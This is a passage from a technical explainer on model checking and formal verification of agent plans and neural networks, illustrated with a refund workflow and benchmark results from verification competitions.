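The plan obeys "never raise the alarm" from every starting state exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check such plans would therefore also be a fast way to show that such puzzles have no solution, and nobody knows one.

### Measured times for agent programs

The satellite program of Dennis, Fisher and colleagues is a belief-desire-intention program, so it chooses actions by applying rules to explicit beliefs and goals. They ran the checks on a MacBook with a dual-core 2.8 GHz processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The first three rows below are for a single satellite, and the fourth is for the agent that assigns positions to four others.

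| What may happen | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster fails | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position, if planning and movement succeed | 33 | 10 s |
| One thruster may fail | The same, if repairs also succeed | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three thrusters may fail | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
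| The formation may change | After a square, the leader eventually believes the others are in a line, if they all respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The state counts are small, but AJPF processed only about one to seven states a second. It runs the agent's real program inside a modified Java virtual machine, and computing a new state may require a lot of logical inference. This also explains why the fourth check took almost as long as the third, even though it had only a fifth as many states. The researchers called the technology "very slow" and made speeding it up their most urgent task.

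These figures are old, but engineers still use AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF because it checks the same code the agent will run. The check runs before the agent starts work, so it does not slow the agent down.

Other tools work on a simplified model of the agent and can be much faster. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports 1.3 seconds for a probabilistic model with 98 states. The newest comparable measurements come from *TraceFix* (2026), a system that repairs the rules that several agents use to coordinate their work. These rules produced anywhere from 30 states to 7.7 million. The largest case was a survey task with seven agents, 17 message channels and six locks. The model checker, TLC, finished every task in under a minute and half of them in under a second.

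*TraceFix* concludes from this that verification time does not track the number of states. That is true of its tasks, but expecting the same of much larger models would be a mistake. In the smallest tasks, starting the program probably takes longer than the search. A search that finishes 7.7 million states within a minute explores at least 128,000 a second. At that speed, the 1.1 trillion states of 20 refund plans would take more than three months.

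Building the complete state space of a robot program in *PROSKILL* (2024) took 112 hours and 17 minutes on one processor of an AMD EPYC 7352 machine. The state space had about 1.5 billion classes of states, each grouping states that differ only in their exact timing, and 23 billion transitions between them. The computer explored about 3,800 classes a second, roughly a thousand times AJPF's rate for states. With the complete state space, the researchers could check all the standard properties of the program, including a condition on landing that never failed. They name state explosion as the limiting factor.

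### Is the plan too long, or does it branch too much?

Dantas and colleagues write that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In their table, the range comes from a single study by Ramani and colleagues, in which a language model translated plans from ordinary language into formal models. The range may therefore reflect the plans in that study more than the limits of model checking. The same table lists *Agentproof*, which checked workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

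The number of states becomes unmanageable when the model must distinguish what each tool returned as well as which tools the agent has used. Length alone doesn't cause this growth. In a known, deterministic world, a fixed list of 300 actions has only 301 states. Free choice at every step doesn't necessarily make the number of states exponential either. An agent that takes 30 steps and can use any of ten tools at each has 10³⁰ possible sequences of tool calls, but if the constraints depend only on which tools it has already used, the model needs at most 2¹⁰ combinations at each of 31 points, or 31,744 states.

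The measurements support this. The behaviour tree with 20,000 nodes had fewer than 20,000 states, but in the same experiments a task on an 18 by 18 grid had about half a million, and one on a 30 by 30 grid had about four million. The larger grid had less than three times as many squares but about eight times as many states, as expected if each state recorded two positions on the grid. In the consensus protocols, the number of rounds hardly affected the running time, but adding one variable had a large effect.

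In practice, though, long plans often branch heavily. Dantas and colleagues have in mind tasks such as software engineering, where an agent may take hundreds of actions. Many of these return a file, error message or test result that nobody could list in advance, and the agent's later choices depend on it. For such agents, even 30 actions may be too many to check. A refund workflow with several hundred steps can still be easy to check if each step has only a few possible outcomes and later steps depend on only a few of them.

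## What if the plan involves chance, continuous quantities or a neural network?

In the models so far, every action has been either possible or impossible, and the number of states has been finite. But in practice, a payment service sometimes fails, a robot's position can be any real number, and a neural network may make the decisions.

### Plans with probabilities

An ordinary model checker returns any possible wrong payment as a counterexample, however unlikely it is. A shop that can't rule out such errors can instead use probabilistic model checking to find out whether the probability of ever breaking the constraint is below some limit, such as 0.001.

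The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. Suppose the shop estimates from its logs what happens each time the agent checks a claim:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| CHECKING | CHECKING (another check needed) | 0.2 |
| CHECKING | CLOSED (settled correctly) | 0.7995 |
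| CHECKING | VIOLATION (paid without approval) | 0.0005 |

CLOSED and VIOLATION are final. Let x be the probability of ever reaching VIOLATION from CHECKING. The agent gets there directly with probability 0.0005, or it needs another check and is back where it started, so

x = 0.0005 + 0.2x

The solution is x = 0.0005 / 0.8 = 0.000625, which is below the limit. A larger chain has one such linear equation for each state. The checker first finds the states that have no path to a violation and sets their probability to 0. Without this step, the equation for CLOSED would be x = x, which any number satisfies.

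The result covers a single request. If CLOSED led to a new request, the equation would be x = 0.0005 + 0.2x + 0.7995x, whose only solution is x = 1, so an agent that works forever will eventually make a wrong payment. Over 1,000 requests, the probability of at least one wrong payment is 1 − (1 − 0.000625)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 46 per cent, so the limit has to state a period or a number of requests.

A Markov decision process adds the agent's choices to a Markov chain. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). A policy is a rule for choosing among the actions, and fixing the policy turns the process into a Markov chain.

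Suppose the agent can check a claim either in the database, with the probabilities above, or by reading the customer's e-mails. The e-mails leave it needing another check half the time and lead to a wrong payment with probability 0.0006. The highest probability of a violation under any policy satisfies

x = max(0.0005 + 0.2x, 0.0006 + 0.5x)

The solution is 0.0012, which is the risk if the agent reads the e-mails every time. Checking the e-mails once is only slightly riskier than checking the database once, but the agent needs more checks if it uses the e-mails. The limit of 0.001 therefore holds if the agent always uses the database, but not for every policy. A computer can find the solution by linear programming, as the smallest x that is at least as large as both expressions. It can also start from x = 0 and repeatedly replace x with the value of the right-hand side until it settles. Replacing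 max with min gives the safest policy.

These answers are accurate only if the estimates are. Volk and colleagues also describe models with a range for each probability. If the shop can tell from its logs only that a database check leads to a wrong payment with a probability between 0.0003 and 0.0009, then x lies between 0.000375 and 0.001125 even if the agent never reads the e-mails, so the shop cannot tell whether it meets the limit.

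### State explosion and sampling

PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, still suffer from state explosion because they need a value for every state. Volk and colleagues use the example of a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two trees, two fruits on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. The full game, with four trees and four fruits on each, has about 22,500. Each tree can have zero to four fruits left, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the raven's position and the last throw of the die multiply that number. Larger models are sometimes feasible. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites a study of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states, which could be represented compactly because their structure was regular.

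Statistical model checking avoids the equations by simulating many runs and counting the violations. It gives an estimate with a stated level of confidence, and the number of runs does not depend on the number of states. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 0.001, the shop needs 2,995 runs without one. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million. But if the true probability is 0.000625, 2,995 runs will contain about two violations on average, and the shop will need many more runs to show that it is within the 0.001 limit.

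Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that sampling works particularly well for Markov chains and for properties that cover a limited period. If the agent has choices, the simulator must follow a policy, and the estimate does not cover worse policies. Special techniques exist for sampling rare events, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting them to language models as an open challenge.

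### Clocks, positions and speeds

Time, position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a search that visits states one at a time never finishes. A verifier can handle time alone exactly by modeling the plan as a timed automaton, which is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same rate. An action can reset a clock to zero, and an arrow between states can require a clock to be above or below a whole number.

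Suppose the shop must decide each claim within three hours. The request resets a clock, and the approve and refuse arrows can be taken only while it reads 3 or less. The clock has infinitely many readings, but 1.2 and 1.7 hours allow the same actions now and, after some waiting, the same actions later. The checker therefore needs to distinguish only eight cases: exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours, the three gaps between them, and anything above 3. With four states, the refund plan has at most 32 combinations of state and clock case.

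With several clocks, the checker must also track the order in which they will reach their next whole numbers. Ten clocks have 10! possible orders, or about 3.6 million, even without ties. An algorithm can therefore still always determine whether a timed automaton can reach a given state, which makes the problem decidable, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of clocks.

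The grouping works because all clocks advance together, but a robot's position changes at a rate that depends on its speed, and its speed changes differently when it is accelerating than when it is braking. A hybrid automaton represents these as separate modes, of which it has a finite number, each with equations for how the continuous quantities change. Ravi and Shyamasundar point out in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems* that reachability is undecidable even for a subclass of linear hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case what such a system can reach.

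Many tools therefore calculate a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes a common method, flowpipe construction. The tool starts with all possible initial states and encloses every state the system can reach in the next short period. It then works out which mode changes are possible and repeats the process, up to a limit on time and mode changes. If the sets never touch a forbidden region, the system is safe up to that limit. If they touch one, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

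The excess from one step becomes part of the starting set for the next, so the error can grow quickly. Suppose the possible positions form a square, and each step turns it by 45 degrees around its centre. If the tool can store only upright rectangles, it needs a square √2 times as wide to contain the tilted one. After eight steps the real square is back where it began, but the calculated one is 16 times as wide. Smaller steps make the error worse. A full turn in 360 one-degree steps gives a square about 480 times as wide.

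This growth is known as the wrapping effect. *HySIA* (2017) reduces it by treating a stretch of motion and the following mode change as a single function, which it encloses only once. HySIA outperformed other tools when the initial uncertainty was small, but Flow\*, which uses more elaborate shapes, did better when the uncertainty was large.

The descriptions of elaborate shapes tend to grow with every step, and simplifying them can be slow. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) reports a 15-step calculation in which an ordinary step took 5 milliseconds on average. The program also replaced the shape with a simpler, larger one four times, and each replacement took 49 seconds on average.

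### Neural networks

The controller of a continuous system may be a neural network. In a 2026 competition reported in the proceedings *ARCH26*, four tools worked on 12 such problems. A network is hard to analyse even apart from the system it controls. Verification usually means checking whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output, for example whether a tiny change to a photograph can make the network misclassify it.

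Many networks consist of rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise, it is off and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. But k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. The networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental system for avoiding aircraft collisions, have 300 units each, which gives up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

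Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding out whether some input breaks a property of such a network is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to confirm by running the network on that input, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case. The reason is that a network can encode the true/false puzzles that also make a fixed list of actions hard to check from every starting state:

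1. Give each value in the puzzle an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
2. For each condition, add a unit that detects whether it fails. For "a or not b or c", this can be max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. For each input x, calculate x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

These results are all 0 only if the input solves the puzzle, so verifying networks is at least as hard as solving these puzzles.

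Not all of these puzzles are hard in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set of 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the competing tools solved all of them.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The Reluplex algorithm temporarily lets a unit's output disagree with its input and then repairs the mismatch. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm may have to split some units, which means considering their on and off cases separately, but often does not need to. The most successful tools in 2026 also try to avoid splitting, but by calculating bounds.

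Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation calculates the range of each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound of 2 for y, which is too high to prove the property.

The bound is too loose because a and b cannot both be 1 for the same x. Branch-and-bound therefore splits the problem. If x is at least 0, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases prove the property, even though two units have four on/off combinations. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting only the cases its bounds have not settled, and it tries inputs that might break the property. In the worst case, it still has to consider exponentially many cases.

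Linear bounds can make even this split unnecessary. For every x in the range, a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this general kind can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but says they are effective in practice.

### How large a network can the tools verify?

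α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, by finding a proof or a counterexample. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for it on some of these problems.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
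| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

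The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved. Researchers originally needed anywhere from seconds to days for one of these problems, and some attempts never finished. The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and two researchers built it in two months with the programming agent Claude Code. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

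Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The largest network in the table had a perfect result, although some of its problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, had the lowest share despite being small. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set was not designed to expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

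The shares do not show how often verification succeeds on a typical image, because the organisers of several sets had removed the easy cases. A test of six image classifiers, trained with the aim of making their robustness provable, gives a better indication. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of the images overall and on 14 per cent for the worst classifier.

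A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGG-16 and about a million times the size of the vision transformers. It also runs once for every word or word fragment it writes, so one decision by an agent may take thousands of passes through the network.

The property to be verified can also be hard to state formally. "Every image within one brightness step of this one" is easy to write as a range of numbers, but "every message that asks for an undeserved refund" is not. The sentence-classification problems come closest to this second kind of property. A language model first turned sentences and their rewordings into lists of numbers, and the tools then verified a small classifier on boxes around those lists. They did not verify the language model, and a new rewording might fall outside the boxes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*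 (2026) concludes that formal methods so far apply only to small networks, but expects that some properties of networks with billions of parameters will become verifiable.

The proof of C1 for the refund plan still holds because it does not depend on how the agent decides. But there is currently no comparable proof that a language model approves the right claims.

### Programs with unbounded memory

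A plan can also have infinitely many states if the agent keeps a counter or list that may grow without limit. Volk and colleagues warn that exploring such a model may never end, so their software stops at a maximum number of states.

Better software cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose a checker could determine, for every possible agent program, whether the agent would ever pay without approval. Someone could then write an agent that runs the checker on a copy of its own code, then pays without approval if the checker predicts it never will, and shuts down without paying if the checker predicts it will. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

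The argument assumes that the agent has as much memory as it needs to run the checker. If its memory has a fixed limit, the number of states is finite and the question is decidable in principle. But a single kilobyte can hold 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different contents, so the limit helps in practice only if it is very tight, such as a maximum of three rechecks. For other programs, a checker can still prove many properties and find many violations, but no checker can give an answer for every program.

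## What makes the check faster, and at what price?

Twenty copies of the refund plan have about 1.1 trillion combined states, but a typical constraint depends on only a few of the differences between those states. A checker can save a lot of time by ignoring the rest. Every method of doing this works better for some plans than for others, and some give only part of the answer.

### Checking one copy at a time

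C1, the rule against paying before approval, concerns a single copy, so if the copies are independent, the checker needs to search only 4 states instead of 4ⁿ. Independent plans that differ can be checked one at a time, so twenty plans with four states each need 20 small checks, covering 80 plan states in total.

These separate checks can miss errors when the copies share data. Suppose all copies store their approvals in one file, and a programming error lets a copy pay whenever the file contains an unused approval. Copy 1 and copy 2 each receive a request, copy 2 approves its own, and copy 1 pays because of that approval. This breaks C1, but a check of copy 1 alone cannot find the violation, because the file then contains only copy 1's approvals.

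Assume-guarantee reasoning lets an engineer check parts separately even when the parts interact. The engineer writes down what each part may assume about the others, checks the part under that assumption, and then checks that the others satisfy it.

Suppose every refund is 10 dollars and 20 copies pay from an account holding 2,000 dollars, enough for 200 payments. With the balance included, the combined model has up to 4²⁰ × 201 states, or about 221 trillion. The shop could instead give each copy an allowance of ten payments. One copy with its allowance has at most 4 × 11 = 44 states, and a search of these shows that it never makes an eleventh payment. The check of each copy can assume that the money for its ten payments is still there, because every other copy is guaranteed to stay within its own allowance, so the account is never overdrawn.

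The faster check requires a stricter rule than the shop needed. A copy that has used up its allowance must turn the next customer away, even if the other copies have hardly spent anything. Someone also has to think of a suitable assumption.

Parts can rely on each other's guarantees in a circle if the guarantees are safety constraints. Some part would have to be the first to break its guarantee, and the separate checks show that no part does so while the others keep theirs. This reasoning fails for response constraints. Suppose agent A always approves after agent B confirms the budget, and B always confirms the budget after A approves. Both agents satisfy their rules if neither ever acts, but then the customer waits forever.

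### Counting identical copies

Some constraints involve several copies at once. The shop might want no more than five copies in APPROVED at any time, to limit how much it owes. It doesn't matter which five they are. Symmetry reduction treats two states as the same if swapping identical copies turns one into the other, so the checker needs to record only how many copies are in each of the plan's four states. For *n* copies, the number of possible counts is

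(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6

This gives 286 states for 10 copies, 1,771 for 20 and 5,456 for 30. At a million states per second, the search for 30 copies takes about five milliseconds instead of 36,500 years.

The search finds that the constraint fails because six copies can each receive and approve a request. If the shop's software blocks approvals while five copies are in APPROVED, the constraint holds and 20 copies can reach only 1,091 of the 1,771 counts.

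Differences between copies reduce the saving. If ten copies follow one version of the plan and ten follow another, the checker has to count each group separately, which gives 286 × 286 = 81,796 states. If all 20 copies differ, every group contains a single copy and the total is back at 4²⁰. A rule that copy 1 always pays before copy 2 also makes the copies different, even if their plans are identical.

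Data can have the same effect. If each copy holds one of 100 refund amounts, it can be in 400 different states instead of four, and there are about 7 × 10³³ ways to distribute 20 copies among them. An account shared by all the copies adds far fewer states because it doesn't distinguish between them. If the account has 201 possible balances, it and the 20 copies together have at most 1,771 × 201 = 355,971 states.

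Counting also discards information about individual copies. If the number in CHECKING never falls below one, the same customer may be waiting forever, or different customers may be taking turns. The counts therefore can't show whether the plan satisfies C2, the rule that every request eventually leads to a payment or a refusal. The checker can instead follow one copy individually and count the other 19. This takes 4 × 1,540 = 6,160 states, and a proof for that one copy applies to all 20 because they are identical.

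### Skipping orders that make no difference

When several agents act one at a time, many states arise only because their actions can happen in different orders. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) calls two actions concurrent if the two orders are equivalent. For such actions, partial-order reduction follows only one order.

Suppose 20 idle copies each receive one request. The requests can arrive in 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) orders, which together pass through 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of READY and CHECKING. A single order passes through 21 of those combinations. The copies need not be identical for this to work.

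The order does matter if the copies share data. If an account holds 100 dollars and two copies are about to pay 60 and 80, whichever pays first prevents the other from paying, so the checker must follow both orders. It must also follow both if the constraint is about order, such as "first come, first served". The checker has to decide which actions are independent before it has seen all the states, so to be safe it must treat doubtful pairs as dependent. In plans with loops, it must also avoid postponing one copy's actions forever, or it could miss an error in that copy.

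Partial-order reduction doesn't speed up the check when all the agents act at the same step, as Gordon's rovers and lander do, because there are no alternative orders to skip. Burch and colleagues say an advantage of their own method is that it can help whether agents act at the same step or at different steps.

### Storing whole sets of states

Their method is symbolic model checking, which represents a set of states by a formula instead of a list. For the refund plan, two bits are enough to identify a copy's state: 00 for READY, 01 for CHECKING, 10 for APPROVED and 11 for PAID. If a and b are the bits of one copy and c and d those of another, the states in which at least one copy is in PAID are those that satisfy

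(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d)

A binary decision diagram represents such a formula as a flow chart. It tests the bits in a fixed order, branches on each value, and ends at 1 if the formula is true and at 0 if it is false. Identical parts of the chart appear only once. The diagram for "at least one of 20 copies is in PAID" has 42 nodes and represents nearly 1.1 trillion states.

The search also works on whole sets:

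1. Start with the diagram for the initial state.
2. Compute the diagram for every state that one more action can reach, and add these states to the set.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing.

Each formula has only one diagram for a given order of bits, so the program can tell immediately whether the set has changed. For 20 independent refund plans, the set stops growing after 60 rounds, because each copy is at most three actions away from READY. If each copy's two bits are adjacent in the order, no set along the way needs more than 1,772 nodes. The final diagram is a single node, 1, because every combination is reachable.

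The order in which a diagram tests the bits can greatly affect its size. If the diagram for "at least one copy is in PAID" tests the first bit of all 20 copies before any second bit, it has to keep track of which first bits were 1, and it grows from 42 nodes to 2,097,152. Sometimes no order helps. Every diagram for multiplying two binary numbers grows exponentially with their length, so a plan that multiplies refund amounts by changing exchange rates could need a very large diagram. Burch and colleagues acknowledge that decision diagrams do not always prevent state explosion.

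### Leaving out details and putting them back

Abstraction simplifies a model by removing details that seem irrelevant to the constraint. The version of the refund plan with payment methods, gift cards and 100 refund amounts has 2,400 states. To check C1, a program might ignore these details and also merge CHECKING and APPROVED into one state, OPEN, which allows every action that either original state allowed.

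| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| READY | request | OPEN |
| OPEN | refuse | READY |
| OPEN | approve | OPEN |
| OPEN | pay | PAID |
| PAID | close | READY |

This three-state plan permits every sequence that the full plan permits, so if C1 held here, it would hold for the full plan too. But the smaller plan also permits "request, pay", which breaks C1. The full plan doesn't permit that sequence, so the violation is a false alarm.

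*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) presents an automatic way to remove such false alarms. A program follows the counterexample through the full model until it reaches a step that is impossible there. Here, the request leads to CHECKING, where the agent cannot pay. The false alarm arose because OPEN also contains APPROVED, where the agent can pay. The program therefore splits OPEN into these two states and checks again. C1 holds in the new four-state plan, which proves it for all 2,400 states of the full model.

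C2 also causes a false alarm in the three-state plan, where the agent can receive a request and then keep approving it without ever paying. The same split removes this false alarm.

How much detail the program must restore depends on the constraint. To check that refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, it needs to track the payment method and the gift card but not the amount, so 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states are enough. For a rule about refunds above 50 dollars, it only needs to separate amounts above 50 dollars from the rest. If copies share an account and the balance decides whether a payment goes through, a model without the balance may keep producing false alarms until the program restores it.

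In the worst case, repeated splitting rebuilds almost the whole model, and the program has wasted its time on the earlier attempts. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that removes a false alarm with the fewest new states is NP-hard, so their program uses a faster method that may add more states than necessary. The program still worked on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 350 variables, which two versions of an established model checker had failed to verify. It simplified 144 of them, needed only three refinements, and found a subtle error in the design.

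### Searching to a fixed depth

A checker can also simplify its task by leaving out some courses of action. Any violation it finds is then real, but finding none does not prove that the plan is correct.

Bounded model checking leaves out every course longer than some limit *k*. In the method Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001) describe, a program first translates the plan's behaviour over a limited number of steps into one large true/false formula, with separate variables for the state at each step. A SAT solver, a program for solving true/false puzzles, then looks for values that make the formula true.

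For example, the faulty refund plan lets loyal customers skip approval. With *k* = 2, the formula is true if the plan starts in READY, both moves follow the plan's arrows, and the agent has paid without approval by the end. The solver finds the solution "request, pay", which is the counterexample. The solver doesn't have to store the states it has visited, and it may find a deep error without examining all the shorter paths one by one.

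An error can always lie just beyond the limit. Suppose the software numbers requests from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0, but keeps old approvals on file. The agent approves and pays request 0, then refuses the next 255 requests. The following request is number 0 again, so the agent finds the old approval and pays at once. The shortest violation has 516 actions:

- 4 for the first request, from its arrival to "close";
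- 2 for each of the 255 refused requests;
- 2 for the last request and its payment.

A search to depth 500 finds nothing wrong with this plan.

A bounded search can prove that there are no violations if someone shows that the shortest violation would lie within the limit. The product of the original refund plan with the automaton for C1 has 12 pairs. The shortest path to a violation never visits a pair twice, so it has at most 11 actions, and a search to depth 11 will find a violation if one exists. This argument is much less useful for large models. For a forbidden combination of states in 20 copies, it gives a limit of more than a trillion actions, even though every combination is reachable within 60 actions. Finding a better limit can be as hard as the original check.

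### Proof by induction

Induction can prove a safety constraint without any limit on depth. The checker shows that the constraint holds at the start and that no single action leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails.

This often fails at the first attempt. In the product for C1, a violation means reaching automaton state 2. The pair (APPROVED, 1), in which a copy is in APPROVED but its latest request has had no approval, is not a violation, but paying there leads to one. The plan can never reach this pair, but the induction covers every pair that is not a violation, reachable or not, so the proof fails.

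The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that the plan reaches neither automaton state 2 nor (APPROVED, 1). Seven of the 12 pairs satisfy this claim. The plan enters APPROVED only through an approval, which puts the automaton in state 0, so no action leads from any of these seven pairs to (APPROVED, 1). The agent can pay only from (APPROVED, 0), and the automaton stays in state 0 when it does. The stronger claim therefore always holds, and so does C1.

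IC3 is an algorithm that looks for such additions automatically. It uses a SAT solver to find a state that is one action away from a violation, then works backwards to check whether the plan can reach that state. If it gets back to the initial state, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it adds a condition that excludes the state and tries to broaden that condition to exclude many similar states. It stops when the conditions it has collected are strong enough for an induction proof.

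Each IC3 solver query covers a single action, so the formulas stay much smaller than in a deep bounded search. The proof can also be short. For 20 independent refund plans, stating the condition about (APPROVED, 1) once for each copy would be enough. But if the copies share data, the necessary conditions may involve many copies at once, and nobody can predict how long IC3 will take to find them. IC3 also handles only safety constraints directly, so response constraints need a translation that adds variables to the model.

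Another program can check an induction proof without repeating the search. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2024), who organise the Hardware Model Checking Competition, made such proofs, called certificates, compulsory in one part of it. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, 2025) reports that checking the certificates took only a fraction of the total verification time.

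### Record state counts

The system with 10¹²⁰ states that Gordon cites was a pipelined circuit, which has several operations in progress at once, each at a different stage. In *Symbolic model checking for sequential circuit verification* (1994), Burch, Clarke and colleagues used decision diagrams to check the design, which had about 5 × 10¹²⁰ states. Four years earlier, most of the same researchers had reported about 5 × 10²⁰ states for a pipelined design in *Sequential circuit verification using symbolic model checking* (1990).

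The paper attributes the result to regularity in the circuit. A regular circuit may treat every bit of a number in much the same way, so adding one bit can double the number of states while making the diagram only slightly larger.

Refund plans can reach a similar number of states. Two hundred independent copies have 4²⁰⁰ states, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. With a good order of the bits, the symbolic search finishes in 600 rounds and never builds a set with more than about 180,000 nodes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. But checking one copy on its own would have proved C1 for all 200. Checking the robot program in *PROSKILL*, by contrast, took more than 112 hours for only about 1.5 billion classes of states.

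The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard the next problem will be. Difficulty depends more on whether the parts are alike, how much they share, and how much of this the constraint depends on. Human effort also contributed to the records. *Bounded Model Checking* credits "mostly manual" abstraction techniques with pushing the limit beyond 10²⁰ states.

### What current tools can solve

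Competitions give a better idea of what to expect because they run many tools on the same problems. The Model Checking Contest uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A Petri net for twenty refund plans would need only four places, one for each state, and 20 tokens. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues) reports on 1,953 versions of 147 models. Each run had 16 gigabytes of memory and either 30 or 60 minutes.

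The best tool for LTL, Tapaal, answered 58,135 of 62,496 questions, or 93 per cent. For the number of states and similar totals, the best tool, tedd, found only 5,490 of 7,812 values, or 70 per cent. Tools can often check whether a constraint holds without counting the states.

The Hardware Model Checking Competition gives each tool an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table shows the winning results from *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025). Liveness constraints, which include response constraints, require that something eventually happen.

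| Circuit description | Constraints | Winner | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bits | Safety | rIC3 | 274 of 330 (83%) |
| Single bits | Liveness | nuXmv | 220 of 264 (83%) |
| Multi-bit numbers | Safety | rIC3 | 267 of 330 (81%) |
| Multi-bit numbers and arrays | Safety | Pono | 165 of 310 (53%) |

These shares would have been higher if the organisers had not removed more than 5,000 problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds. Arrays, which represent memory or tables of data, were clearly the hardest. Agents that work with customer records may therefore be harder to check, since a detailed model of such an agent may need similar tables.

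The tools can also make mistakes. In the 2025 competition, Preiner and colleagues found errors in 9 of the 992 certificates for claims that a circuit had no violation. TY, a tool built with the help of generative AI, was a newcomer to the 2026 Petri net contest. It gave 147 wrong answers among the 45,041 that Kordon and colleagues used to judge its reliability, while Tapaal gave none among 182,819.

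Giving a check more time often does not help. *EvolveGen* (2026) analysed existing hardware problems and found that a model checker either solved them in less than 100 seconds or failed to solve them within an hour in most cases. If a check is still running after an hour, a different technique or a simpler model will probably help more than waiting another hour.

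## How much of the time is human work?

When a check will not finish, a person usually has to find another way to do it. Even for small plans, nearly all the time is human work. A computer can search the 12 pairs for C1 in a fraction of a millisecond, but first a person had to decide that the ban on paying restarts with each request and find a formula that expresses this.

In a verification, people decide what the constraints are, write the constraints and the model in a formal language, and guide the proof if the machine cannot finish it alone. The proof for the refund plan needs no guidance, but a proof about a large program can need years of it.

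### Guiding a proof: the seL4 kernel

The standard reference for human proof effort is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved that its C code conforms to it. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step. In a presentation about the project, NICTA (2009) gave the effort in person-years, each being one person's work for a year:

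| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Design, as a prototype in the language Haskell | 2 person-years |
| First version in C | 2 weeks |
| Debugging and testing | 2 months |
| Proof about the kernel | 12 person-years |
| General tools and theory for such proofs | 10 person-years |
| Total | about 25 person-years |

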